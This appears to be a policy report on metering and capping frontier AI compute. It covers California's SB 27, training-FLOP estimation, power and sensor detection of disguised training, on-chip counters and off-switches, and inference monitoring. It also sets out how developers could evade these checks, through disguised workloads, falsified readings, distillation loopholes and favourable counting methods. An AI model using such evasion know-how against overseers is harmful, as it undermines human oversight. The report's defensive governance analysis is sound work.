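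total compute needed = present research compute / permitted share

Here, that is 60 / 0.4 = 150 units, which means growing by half. OpenAI's capacity grew about 3.1-fold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a company would reach 150 units in a little over four months. After a year it would have about 308 units, and the 40% cap would let it use 123 for research, twice as many as before the law.

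Without the cap, a company that kept 60% of its compute for research would have 185 units for research after a year, so the cap would still cut its research compute by a third. The company would also need customers or another permitted use for the extra capacity. But if compute kept growing this quickly, a 40% cap would not reduce research compute below today's level.

One remedy is to lower the percentage regularly. To hold research at 40 units while total compute tripled each year, the regulator would have to reduce the cap from 40% to 30% after three months, 23% after six and 13% after a year. Another remedy is to combine the percentage cap with an absolute limit and require companies to meet both. Research compute then couldn't exceed the limit however much total compute grew, but the regulator would have to choose and defend a number.

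The law also has to define the total compute that the percentage is based on. A laboratory inside a large company such as Google might count only its own chips, or all of its parent's chips, which do far more work for customers. Counting all the parent's chips would allow much more research under the same percentage.

### What SB 27 would limit

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would put a share cap into law. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026, and its sponsors are Attorney General Rob Bonta and the advocacy groups Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. Legislators have not yet considered the bill, and its text may change. The session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White.

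The bill's limits would apply to "very large frontier developers", defined as companies that pass its $1 billion spending test and have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP. The spending test counts staff pay as well as compute, as Lifland and colleagues explain. Becker said the bill would cover the five fastest-moving laboratories but did not name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

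Two limits would start on 1 April 2027. The cap would restrict the share of its compute that a company could use for frontier research and development, but the bill leaves the percentage blank. Lifland and colleagues say the cap includes training, experiments and running AI agents, which is broader than the cap on self-improving AI that some news reports describe.

The other limit is a waiting period for new models. For a set time after last changing a frontier model's weights, a company could not use the model internally to automate frontier research, or use its output to significantly improve how the company designs or trains frontier models. It could still train the model further, evaluate it, offer it to customers and use it for safety and security. Each further round of training would restart the waiting period, so a company that updated its model every month might never be able to use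 the latest version to automate frontier research if the period was longer than a month.

The length of the wait is also blank. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a wait of 14 days, Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days for legislation, and the AI Futures Project proposed nine months from the end of a model's training. The group thinks a nine-month wait would also give society more time to respond to new abilities, because the public would usually get access to a model before the company used it for research.

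The Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter, Focal News reports, so it could keep lowering the percentage as companies grew. From July 2027, the office could also slow AI progress in other ways. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, it would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options. Those conditions protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but they could make a quarterly review hard to finish on time.

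A separate part of the bill would require monthly compute reports, though each developer could choose its own counting method. Violations would carry civil penalties.

The April start date is ambitious, because new California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year. An urgent law can take effect immediately, but only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, would decide whether to sign the bill. Congress could also intervene. According to Newsweek, the draft Great American AI Act would override for three years any state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, although nobody has formally introduced it.

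The first reactions came mostly from people who already worried about advanced AI, and many were favourable. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI policy, endorsed SB 27 but said he would not have endorsed a similar bill a year earlier, for fear that it would be implemented badly or too aggressively. He reports that some OpenAI employees also supported it, while another, who writes as Roon, had doubts about capping a fraction of compute. SB 27 is not the most restrictive proposal before the legislature, because lawmakers also introduced SB 11, which would impose a moratorium.

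### The exemption for smaller models

Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 but object strongly to one of its exemptions. The waiting period and the cap apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so a company could avoid much of the law by doing its research with smaller models. Lifland and colleagues think algorithms are improving so quickly that a new model below the threshold can probably beat the older, larger models that have already been through the waiting period of several months. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

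The size of this loophole depends on the pace of algorithmic progress and on how much compute the older models took to train. Suppose the waiting period is six months and the best model a company may still use for research took 10^26 FLOP to train. A new model just below 10^25 FLOP could match it only if developers had become ten times more efficient in that time. At the nine-month doubling rate, a tenfold gain takes about two and a half years. If the older model took only 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, developers would need a 1.5-fold gain, which takes about five months, and the exemption would defeat the waiting period almost completely.

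Algorithms may now be improving faster than the nine-month rate. Developers can also help small models catch up by training them on a larger model's answers or letting them reason for longer before they respond, and the rate does not measure these gains well. The bill restricts what a company can do with a new frontier model's output, but a court might have to decide whether training a small research assistant on that output counts as improving frontier training.

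The exemption could matter even more for the cap. Researchers often test an idea on small models before using it in a large one. If the compute used for those tests did not count as frontier research, a company could move many of its experiments below 10^25 FLOP and save its allowance for the final training run. It would have to do without large experiments, which sometimes reveal problems that small ones miss, so the law would still slow it down somewhat.

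Lifland and colleagues worry about coverage for the same reason. The $1 billion test counts only spending on models above 10^25 FLOP, so a company might escape the cap altogether by shifting its budget to smaller models. Startups could also do research with a large developer's newest model without a waiting period, and the results might get back to the developer.

Without the exemption, the law would have to separate models that do AI research from the many small models that companies train for purposes such as filtering spam or sorting documents. One solution would be to drop the size test only for models that a very large developer uses in frontier research. Smaller companies would remain exempt, as would a large developer's spam filter.

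Even without the exemption, Lifland and colleagues fear that the bill would do too little and take effect too late. One of them expects AI to surpass human AI researchers around May 2027, a month after the limits would begin, and the others expect it later that year. These are personal forecasts from people who anticipate unusually fast progress. If they are right, the starting date may matter more than the percentage.

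### A minimum share for safety

A company that has to use less compute for ordinary research will use the rest for something else. The AI Futures Project recommends requiring some of that compute to go to safety research. SB 27 similarly allows the Office of Emergency Services to set a minimum share for reducing risk, also from July 2027.

Safety research and capabilities research can be hard to tell apart. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, and a company knows far more about its own experiments than a regulator does. To get around this, the AI Futures Project proposes letting a company run whatever it likes on the safety share of its compute, provided it publishes the results and most of the code. A company that secretly used this compute to improve its products would pay the full cost, while its competitors would share the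 benefit.

A company may not want to test its best models and methods if publishing the work will reveal how they operate, so it could fill the quota with less relevant research. The group would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and ask outside auditors for further exceptions. Companies could also donate the compute to independent safety organisations. The group also suggests that auditors could instead check the research in private and estimate how much it helped the company's main models, but this would require the judgements that publication avoids.

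Under the proposal, the minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies wasted it, and rise to perhaps 25% once the system seemed to work. For a company with OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, 5% would be about 85,000 H100-equivalents and 25% about 425,000. It isn't clear that safety researchers could make good use of the larger amount, since much of their work depends more on people and ideas than on chips. Starting at 5% would give a regulator time to find out whether they could.

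## Metering a training run

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP works only if developers can calculate how much compute a training run used and a regulator can check the figure. Today both have to rely on estimates. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate compute, one based on the chips a developer used and the other on the model's design.

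### Estimating from the chips

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds in use, the peak speed of one chip and the utilisation.

Suppose a developer rents 3,500 chips for 90 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, and achieves 40% utilisation:

3,500 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 1.09 × 10^25 FLOP

An invoice and a datasheet supply the first three numbers, but utilisation usually has to come from the developer. It typically falls between 20% and 60% when companies train language models, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre. Across that range, the result for the same chips and the same 90 days varies threefold:

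| Utilisation | Training compute | Above the EU threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.54 × 10^25 FLOP | No |
| 30% | 0.82 × 10^25 FLOP | No |
| 40% | 1.09 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes |
| 50% | 1.36 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes |
| 60% | 1.63 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes |

The run crosses the threshold at about 37% utilisation. Outsiders often have to guess a run's utilisation. In one worked example, the European Commission assumed 50% and estimated that a small language model trained with 370,000 hours on H100 chips had used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 30%, the estimate would have been about 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

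The peak speed can also cause errors. A chip typically performs twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision. If the developer in the example had trained with 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, the total would have been about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, for the same rental bill.

### Estimating from the model

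The other method needs no information about chips. For most large language models, the formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, mostly its weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The system then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. A model with 100 billion parameters and 18 trillion training tokens would therefore need:

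6 × 10^11 × 1.8 × 10^13 = 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP

This nearly matches the first hardware estimate, so the two sets of figures could plausibly describe the same run. Erben and colleagues report that, for real training runs, the two methods usually give similar answers but can differ by up to a factor of two.

For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only those active parameters. If a model had a trillion parameters but used 100 billion at a time, counting them all would make the estimate ten times too high. The formula also leaves out some of the computation needed to process very long texts. This made little difference for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for which Erben and colleagues compared the simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with a detailed one of 4.06 × 10^25.

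A developer can use this method before training starts, since it has already chosen the model's size and the amount of data. The hardware method is usually more practical for a regulator, because developers treat model designs and dataset sizes as trade secrets, while a compute provider can confirm how many chips a customer rented. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for this reason and because it works for any training technique.

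### The permitted error and what counts

The European Commission lets developers use any method, provided they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must document their assumptions and uncertainties. A developer that reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25 and still met the accuracy standard.

Developers also need to know which operations to include. The general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, but the guidelines list several exceptions:

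| Counts towards the total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Testing the finished model |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that the public can access |
| Training any existing weights that the developer merges into the model | Training a "parent" model that then teaches the new one |
| | Training helper models, such as those that score the new model's answers |
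| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

These rules can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters generates 2 trillion tokens of training data for a new model. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this uses 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, all of which counts even if the developer keeps only a tenth of the text. If the rest of the training takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the total is 1.06 × 10^25, just above the threshold. If the developer made the synthetic data public, only the 9 × 10^24 FLOP would count, and the model would fall below the threshold.

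The exception for parent models leaves a bigger gap. Ansari describes a loophole in which a developer trains a powerful model above the threshold, never releases it, and uses it to teach a smaller model that stays below the threshold. Under the guidelines, the compute used to train the first model does not count towards the second model's total.

The exceptions also make the hardware method harder to apply. A cluster may train a model, test it and run helper models at the same time, and chip-level records often cannot separate these jobs. Because of this problem, Erben and colleagues advised against excluding particular techniques. A regulator working from hardware records will therefore tend to overestimate the official total, and will need the developer's help to subtract the exempt work.

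### Billing records

Ansari rates several sources of compute readings by how soon regulators could use them. Billing records are ready now. Besides chip-hours, cloud companies often record which chips a customer rented and how they were connected.

The run in the example would appear on the bill as 7.56 million chip-hours. That doesn't settle whether the run crossed the threshold, but a regulator could use bills to rule out many other customers. With chips of this speed, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take 2.8 million chip-hours at 100% utilisation and 13.9 million at 20%. A regulator could therefore ignore customers below the first figure, look closely at those above the second, and require evidence of utilisation from those in between. Both figures would halve if the customer used 8-bit numbers.

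Bills don't show whether a customer trained one large model or fifty small ones, and they miss developers that own their chips.

### Power draw

Data centres already have electricity meters, and these cover developers that own their chips. Ansari considers power readings ready to use for finding large computing sites, but says regulators would have to combine them with other signals to identify AI training. BLOOM, an openly available language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts. If 20,000 H100s draw 25 megawatts before cooling, the 3,500 similar chips in the example would draw about 4.4 megawatts, far more than BLOOM but still well below California's 10-megawatt reporting threshold.

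The pattern of power use over the day gives some clues about what the chips are doing. Training runs continuously, while demand for inference rises and falls with the number of customers. But the difference is small: in the typical daily profiles that *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) uses for grid planning, average power is 98.7% of the peak for training and 92.3% for inference. An inference service with steady demand could easily look like a training run. Climate models and other scientific computing can also draw steady power for weeks.

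Much faster measurements reveal more. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published study had measured how often power-based detection raises false alarms. That September, Gargiulo and Kulp reported the error rates of a working prototype in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and measured the current up to ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work.

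The researchers' software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were new to it. The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in the chip's power draw when it updated the model's weights, because this step depends mainly on moving data in and out of memory. Inference has no such step. When the researchers disguised training as inference, the software still caught most of it after learning from other disguises, and every disguise made training considerably slower.

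An outside probe has the major advantage of not relying on the chip owner's software, but someone has to install it inside the data centre and protect it from tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp expect this would probably require continuous monitoring on site. They tested only one chip, with models of up to 21 billion parameters, so it isn't yet clear how well the method would work on a cluster of thousands of chips training a much larger model.

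### Software that classifies workloads

Software can also identify what kind of job a chip is running from its built-in sensors, which report temperature, power draw and memory use. Ansari rates this method as ready where customers cooperate, but says it needs more work to resist deliberate evasion. He cites 95% accuracy at identifying AI training.

The 95% figure measures how well software could identify the type of neural network each job involved. It comes from *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (Weiss, McDonald and colleagues, 2022), which used 3,430 jobs from a computing cluster at MIT, all of them deep learning. Researchers had run and labelled the jobs themselves, using ten families of models on Nvidia V100 chips (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022, *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*). The result shows that sensor readings contain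 a lot of information about a job, but not how well software can tell AI training from other work, especially on the much larger clusters that companies use today.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether software can recognise training from a chip's sensor readings. The researchers ran 162 kinds of job on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop processor to the B200 used in data centres. They took nine sensor readings a second and used them to train the software. It was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work. It was also at least 99% accurate on undisguised jobs run on a chip model that was not in its training data. It caught most disguised training too, but did much worse against the most sophisticated disguises when its training data did not include them.

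The method works because training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference, so it uses more energy for the same amount of text. The precision of a chip's calculations is a weaker signal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that it probably won't reliably distinguish training from inference, because some developers also train at low precision. Watching for changes to a model's weights in memory looks more promising, and the report estimates that this could be possible within three years.

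A false alarm rate of 3% could still cause a lot of work. Suppose a cloud company checks 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training. The software would correctly flag about 99 training jobs but also flag about 300 others, so three-quarters of its alarms would be false. The company could avoid most of the false alarms by checking only jobs from the few customers whose billing records show enough chip-hours to matter.

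Classification shows the type of work and billing records show its scale, but neither supplies the utilisation figure that the hardware method needs. Nvidia chips report a number called "GPU utilisation", but it measures the share of time a chip is busy, and a chip can be busy all day while running at 30% of its maximum speed.

The readings also have to be genuine. A cloud customer can't easily falsify them, because the cloud company controls the machine's underlying software. A developer with its own data centre could report false readings or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari say that to prevent this, the chip would need a protected way to read its sensors, a signature on every reading, and a check that nobody had altered the monitoring software.

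### Counters on the chip

A counter that recorded every operation would remove the need to estimate utilisation. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for FLOP, memory access and data traffic, but they are meant to help engineers find faults, and an owner could falsify the results. A counter for regulators would need much stronger protection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests reading it inside a secure enclave, an isolated part of the processor that other software can't inspect or change.

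Ansari compares three designs:

| Design | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt the counters that chips already have | Lowest, because most of the hardware exists | Easiest for the chip's owner to manipulate |
| Spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip | Under 1% of the area of an H100 | Each block is exposed to physical attack |
| Add a separate processor inside a sealed enclosure | An extra processor and enclosure, and an unknown loss of speed | A single successful attack could defeat it |

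*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes the second design, which builds thousands of small blocks into a chip. Each block holds an allowance that falls as the chip works, and the chip stops if nobody renews the allowance. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The design's main strength is that an attacker would have to defeat thousands of blocks. Ansari doubts that such small blocks have enough room for protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage.

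The third design places a "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and everything outside it, where it can monitor all the data and instructions going in and out. If someone opened the enclosure, the system would erase the secret key it uses to sign its reports. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) explain in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that these processors could combine their readings across many chips to certify that a model took less than a certain amount of compute, without revealing the exact total. This would suit a threshold rule well, because the regulator mainly needs to know whether a model is above the threshold. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but accept that early ones may be less secure.

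Ansari favours using more than one design. Adapted counters could come first, for domestic rules and cooperative companies, and sealed processors could later verify international agreements.

How secure a counter must be depends partly on how close a run is to the threshold. A developer would have to hide about 8% of the example run's 1.09 × 10^25 FLOP, or the work of roughly 285 chips, to bring the reported total below 10^25. To get a run of 10^26 FLOP under the same threshold, it would have to falsify the readings from at least 90% of its chips. Ansari argues that even governments with specialised laboratories could not realistically alter thousands of chips one by one. He is more worried about someone inserting a flaw at the factory, which would affect every chip in a production run. He thinks a counter is secure enough if cheating costs companies more than complying and tampering by governments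 leaves evidence that inspectors can find.

The main problem is how long counters would take to deploy. Ansari cites five and a half to eight years for developing and spreading on-chip mechanisms in general, not for each design separately. If work had started when he published his review in April 2026, most large clusters would have counters between late 2031 and early 2034. By then, better algorithms may have made today's thresholds much too high.

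Nobody appears to have announced a working prototype since Ansari's review. Researchers have made more progress with equipment outside the chip, such as Gargiulo and Kulp's probe. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes another device that would record the data entering and leaving a cluster. Nobody has built it, but its parts are on sale or quick to adapt, and according to the paper's calculations they could handle a cluster of 100,000 chips. Such equipment could reach data centres sooner than a new generation of chips, and it would work with the chips already there. But neither device counts operations, so a regulator that used them would still need a reliable figure for utilisation.

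## Metering inference, and separating research from service

A training run ends with a compute total that a regulator can ask for. Inference has no such total because it consists of many small requests that continue for as long as anyone uses the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU's AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and Britain's emerging code of practice for frontier AI. All three set thresholds for training compute, and none attaches a duty to inference.

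### Why inference is harder to meter

The amount of compute behind a single token varies a lot. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give this approximation for a language model:

operations per token ≈ 2 × parameters + 2 × layers × attention width × context length

Layers are the model's successive stages of processing. Context length is the number of tokens the model takes into account, and attention width is the length of the list of numbers each layer produces when it compares a token with earlier ones. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, 80 layers and an attention width of 8,192. The second part of the formula adds less than 1% to the total with 1,000 tokens of context, but about 66% with 100,000. A token from a model a tenth of the size would take roughly a tenth of the compute.

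The number of tokens used to produce each answer also varies. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it replies, and a user can ask for 100 answers and keep the best one.

Small requests quickly add up to more compute than training. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference, so a model's inference compute matches its training compute once it has processed three times as many tokens in use as in training. If the 100-billion-parameter model trained on 18 trillion tokens, it would reach that point after processing 54 trillion tokens in use. A service handling a billion requests a day, at 1,000 tokens each, would process that many in 54 days.

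Several companies may also sell access to the same model. Customers can use Anthropic's Claude through Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon and Google, so a regulator would have to combine the three companies' records without counting any request twice. The customer, the provider's headquarters and the data centre may all be in different countries. Some networks divide the processing of a single request among computers with different owners.

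Models that run on private machines are the hardest to meter. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a provider, so nobody else has a record of its use. Ansari concludes that only controls on the chips themselves could cover these models. Most proposals would leave someone with a laptop alone anyway, so this gap matters mainly for organisations that run open-weight models on thousands of their own chips.

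### Twenty ways to monitor and control inference

Ansari's survey covers twenty mechanisms: six for monitoring inference, seven for verifying the evidence and seven for restricting what users or models can do. He rated how ready each was, using academic papers and documentation that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon had published by May 2026.

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
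| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially | 15 | Token counts, customer accounts, usage limits, output filters, suspending a customer |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of further work | 2 | Attestation that a model ran in a secure enclave |
| Requires research | Important parts are missing and may take 5 to 10 years | 2 | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer |
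| Speculative | Nobody has put the idea into production | 1 | Measuring the energy each request uses |

Token counting is the closest of these to a meter. All four companies record the tokens going into and out of each request, and count reasoning tokens separately where a model uses them. Providers already bill customers this way, so a regulator could probably get totals soon. But the regulator would also need the model's size and the length of each text to convert those totals into operations, and developers often keep model sizes secret.

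The finding that fifteen mechanisms are deployable means only that they have a commercial technical basis. A government might still be unable to rely on them. For example, providers can report which region handled a request, but these reports are based on their routing settings and do not prove where the chip was.

Ansari assigned the ratings himself. A second person independently rated a random sample of seven and agreed exactly on five. The second rater placed the other two, signatures on an AI agent's actions and access to a model's reasoning, one step further from being ready. Accepting those two judgements would reduce the fifteen to thirteen.

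Cohen's kappa measures how much raters agree after allowing for chance, and equals 1 when they agree completely. It was 0.74 when large disagreements counted more heavily and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. Ansari acknowledges that seven mechanisms are too few for either figure to be precise.

The mechanisms work much better against dishonest customers than against dishonest operators, meaning the companies or governments that run the models. This table shows how many of the twenty Ansari considers adequate against each:

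| Adversary's resources | Against a customer | Against an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High, such as a state | 3 | 0 |

Seventeen of the twenty mechanisms are inadequate against an operator with a state's resources. Secure enclaves, signatures on an agent's actions, and usage limits offer partial protection. Most of the seventeen rely on the operator to keep honest records or leave its filters on, and an operator with its own data centre can choose not to do either. This is a serious weakness for compute metering, because the operator is usually the company the regulator wants to meter.

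People who retrain a model can remove its built-in safeguards. Controls outside the model, such as a separate filter or the power to close an account, can still work if the provider runs them.

### Dividing a company's compute by purpose

To enforce a cap on research compute like SB 27's, a regulator has to know both how much compute each job used and what it was for. According to Data Governance Signal, the bill's monthly reports would show how developers divide their compute among reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers.

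The sensors that distinguish training from inference cannot separate research from service. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with contributors to a Google DeepMind newsletter. Developers now also use significant amounts of compute to generate training data, teach models to reason and train small models on the answers of larger ones. Much of this work involves generating text, and a chip may behave in much the same way when it generates text for a customer.

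Larsen and Dean propose that companies log the chip-hours each job uses, along with the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. The log would separate research, inference for customers, internal inference and monitoring. It would also record whether the results of inference feed into training and link an AI agent to any experiments it starts. People and AI systems would then decide which jobs improve the company's models.

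Larsen and Dean give the example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. Smaller shares include 4% for software that checks for misuse, 4% for research that does little to improve capabilities, and 7% that sits idle. They suggest publishing such figures every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classified as not improving capabilities. They admit that they have no precise definition of capabilities work and that there are many edge cases.

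Some common activities fit more than one category:

| Activity | Why it is ambiguous | A possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents writing code | The same agent may repair the billing system and then write training software | Classify each task by its project |
| Serving customers and later training on their data | The compute serves a customer now and research later | Correct earlier reports when training begins |
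| A model practising problems during training | This is technically inference, but its purpose is to improve the model | Count it as research |
| Testing a new model | Tests can reveal dangers and also show how to improve performance | Exempt only specified safety tests |

Coding agents are likely to cause the most disputes as they take over more research. A programmer might ask an agent to speed up software that both serves customers and runs experiments. The company could divide the agent's compute between service and research according to how much each uses the software, but research might benefit much more than its share of use suggests. A simpler rule would count all mixed work as research, which would prevent evasion but overstate how much research a company does.

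Customer data is hard to classify because a company may serve a customer in January and decide in June to train on the conversation. In Larsen and Dean's example, customer service that feeds into training accounts for 2% of all compute, and counting it as capabilities work raises that category's share from 64% to 66%. If the company later trained on every conversation, the same approach would count all its customer service as capabilities work, even though the computation was the same. A rule could instead count only the compute behind the conversations that a company trains on. The company would then need to track those conversations through later copying and rewriting, which would be difficult if it had agreed not to keep the customer's text.

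Because safety and capabilities research overlap, a company could also present ordinary research as safety research, a practice called "safetywashing". *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would exempt only work that reduces risks to society and does not improve a model's capabilities. Examples include removing child sexual abuse material from training data and teaching models to refuse criminal requests. The developer would have to justify each exemption in a report that auditors could check. Larsen and Dean also count mixed work as capabilities research. This rule makes evasion harder, but a company close to its cap might abandon a useful safety technique because it also improved the model.

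Separating the three purposes would also show where extra compute for safety came from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can take it from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from capabilities research delays new capabilities and gives safety researchers more time, while taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. In the main version of the model, moving compute from customers to safety work, mostly early on, reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower.

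These percentages depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. It is more useful for drafters to know that, under the rules Gan tested, committing a fixed share to safety research before knowing how well that research will work does little harm, unless it also improves capabilities. A minimum share for safety is therefore a safer choice if the regulator can tell safety work from capabilities work.

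### The criticism of SB 27's counting method

SB 27 would measure compute in operations and let each developer choose how to count them. Lifland and colleagues say this is unfair and can be gamed. A developer could choose a counting method and assign its chips so as to make its reported research share as small as possible. Companies with more kinds of chips would have more opportunities to do this.

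Suppose a company has 1,000 identical chips. Half do research and half serve customers, and all of them run for one hour. The research chips use 16-bit numbers, while the customer chips use 8-bit numbers, which double the operations a chip can perform in an hour. The table counts one hour of 16-bit work as one unit of operations:

| | Research | Customer service | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
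| Chip-hours | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Operations | 500 | 1,000 | 33% |

The company would exceed a 40% cap measured in chip-hours but comply with one measured in operations. In general, if research takes a share s of the chip-hours and each customer chip performs k times as many operations per hour:

research share of operations = s / (s + k × (1 − s))

When k is 2, the company can use up to 57% of its chip-hours for research and still report 40%. If it served customers using an even shorter number format that raised k to 4, it could use up to 73%.

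These figures assume that every chip runs at the same share of its maximum speed, but chips that generate text often spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. If the research chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed and the customer chips at only 10%, research would account for 67% of the operations actually performed. The company could therefore report either 33% or 67% for the same hour, depending on whether it counted possible or actual operations.

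Moving research to slower chips lowers the figure but delays experiments, and using shorter number formats lowers it but can make a model's answers worse. Choosing a more favourable counting method has almost no downside for the company, so it is probably the bigger problem. It also means that two companies doing the same amount of research could report very different shares.

### Choosing a unit

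No unit suits every purpose, and each has a different weakness:

| Unit | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Providers already count them for billing | The compute per token varies, and many research jobs do not produce tokens for a customer |
| Operations | They match existing training thresholds | The total depends on number format and utilisation |
| Chip-hours | Compute providers already record them | An hour on an old chip counts the same as an hour on a new one |
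| Adjusted chip-hours | They allow for differences between chips | Someone has to decide how much each chip is worth |
| Money | Auditors can check invoices | Prices vary, and a company does not pay rent on its own chips |

Adjusted chip-hours seem the best choice for a cap on research. A chip can't do research during an hour it spends serving customers, however many operations it performs. Larsen and Dean propose converting chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and making companies publish the conversion ratios. But if each company could choose its own ratios, much of SB 27's problem would return. Suppose 500 H100s do research while 500 newer chips serve customers. Research takes 33% of the total if each newer chip counts as two H100s, but only 20% if each counts as four.

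Spending is more useful as a second check alongside compute. A company that buys answers from another developer's model knows what it paid but often doesn't know how much compute the answers took. Paying people to write training data costs a lot but uses almost no compute. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, so that a developer cannot avoid the rules by replacing one with the other.

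A fixed rule for dividing compute would have to settle at least these points:

- **Conversion ratios.** The regulator could publish one ratio for each type of chip and apply it to every job, whatever number format the job used.
- **Idle chips.** In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities research takes 64% of all compute but 69% of the compute in use. If idle chips counted towards the total, a company could reduce its research share by buying old chips and leaving them switched off.
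- **Outside compute.** The rule should say how to count rented chips and research that a company does with another developer's model.
- **Mixed work.** Companies need a default category for jobs with more than one purpose, and a deadline for correcting reports when customer data later enters training.
- **The reporting period.** Under an annual average, a company could spend 80% of its compute on research for six months and almost none for the next six. A monthly limit would prevent this.
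- **Permitted error.** The European Commission's 30% margin for training estimates would be too generous here, because a company that reported 40% could really have used 52%.

A single table of ratios would overvalue some chips and undervalue others, but every company would have to use the same one. The regulator would also need to add new chips as they went on sale. Casper and colleagues suggest reviewing accounting standards every three or six months.

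## Keeping compute accounts and having them audited

An agreed unit lets a regulator add up a company's compute, but the total is only as reliable as the records behind it. A licensing scheme would need records from several parties, so that an auditor could check them against each other.

### The records a scheme would need

| Record | Who keeps it | What an auditor can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
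| Chip ownership and transfers | Chipmakers, sellers and owners | The other party's record of the sale, and a count of serial numbers on site |
| Customer identity | Compute providers | Company registers, payment details and official documents |
| Chip-hours by use | Compute providers for the hours, developers for the use | Bills, power readings and job logs |
| Declarations of large training runs | Developers | Chip-hours during the run |

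A chip register could work like the DEA's ARCOS database, with the buyer and seller both reporting each sale. Because chips last for years, owners would also have to report when they move, resell or scrap them. Otherwise an owner could claim to have scrapped a chip that was still running somewhere else.

Different companies usually hold the records of a job's hours and its purpose, and a declaration connects the two. Before a large run, the developer would state which chips it planned to use, for how long and for how many operations, and afterwards it would report what happened.

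The law must also specify how long companies have to keep these records. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that California, New York and Illinois require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep. If a compute law had the same gap, an auditor who came once a year might find that the company had already deleted most of its job logs.

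### Four roles for compute providers

Governments already have banks look for money laundering by their customers and airlines verify who is on board. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute providers could do something similar for AI, in four roles.

The first role is securing the chips and the models on them. Providers already have guards, cameras and firewalls, which can probably stop opportunistic attackers but not hackers working for a government. Security matters for compute accounting because someone who steals a model gets the benefit of a training run recorded only in the victim's accounts.

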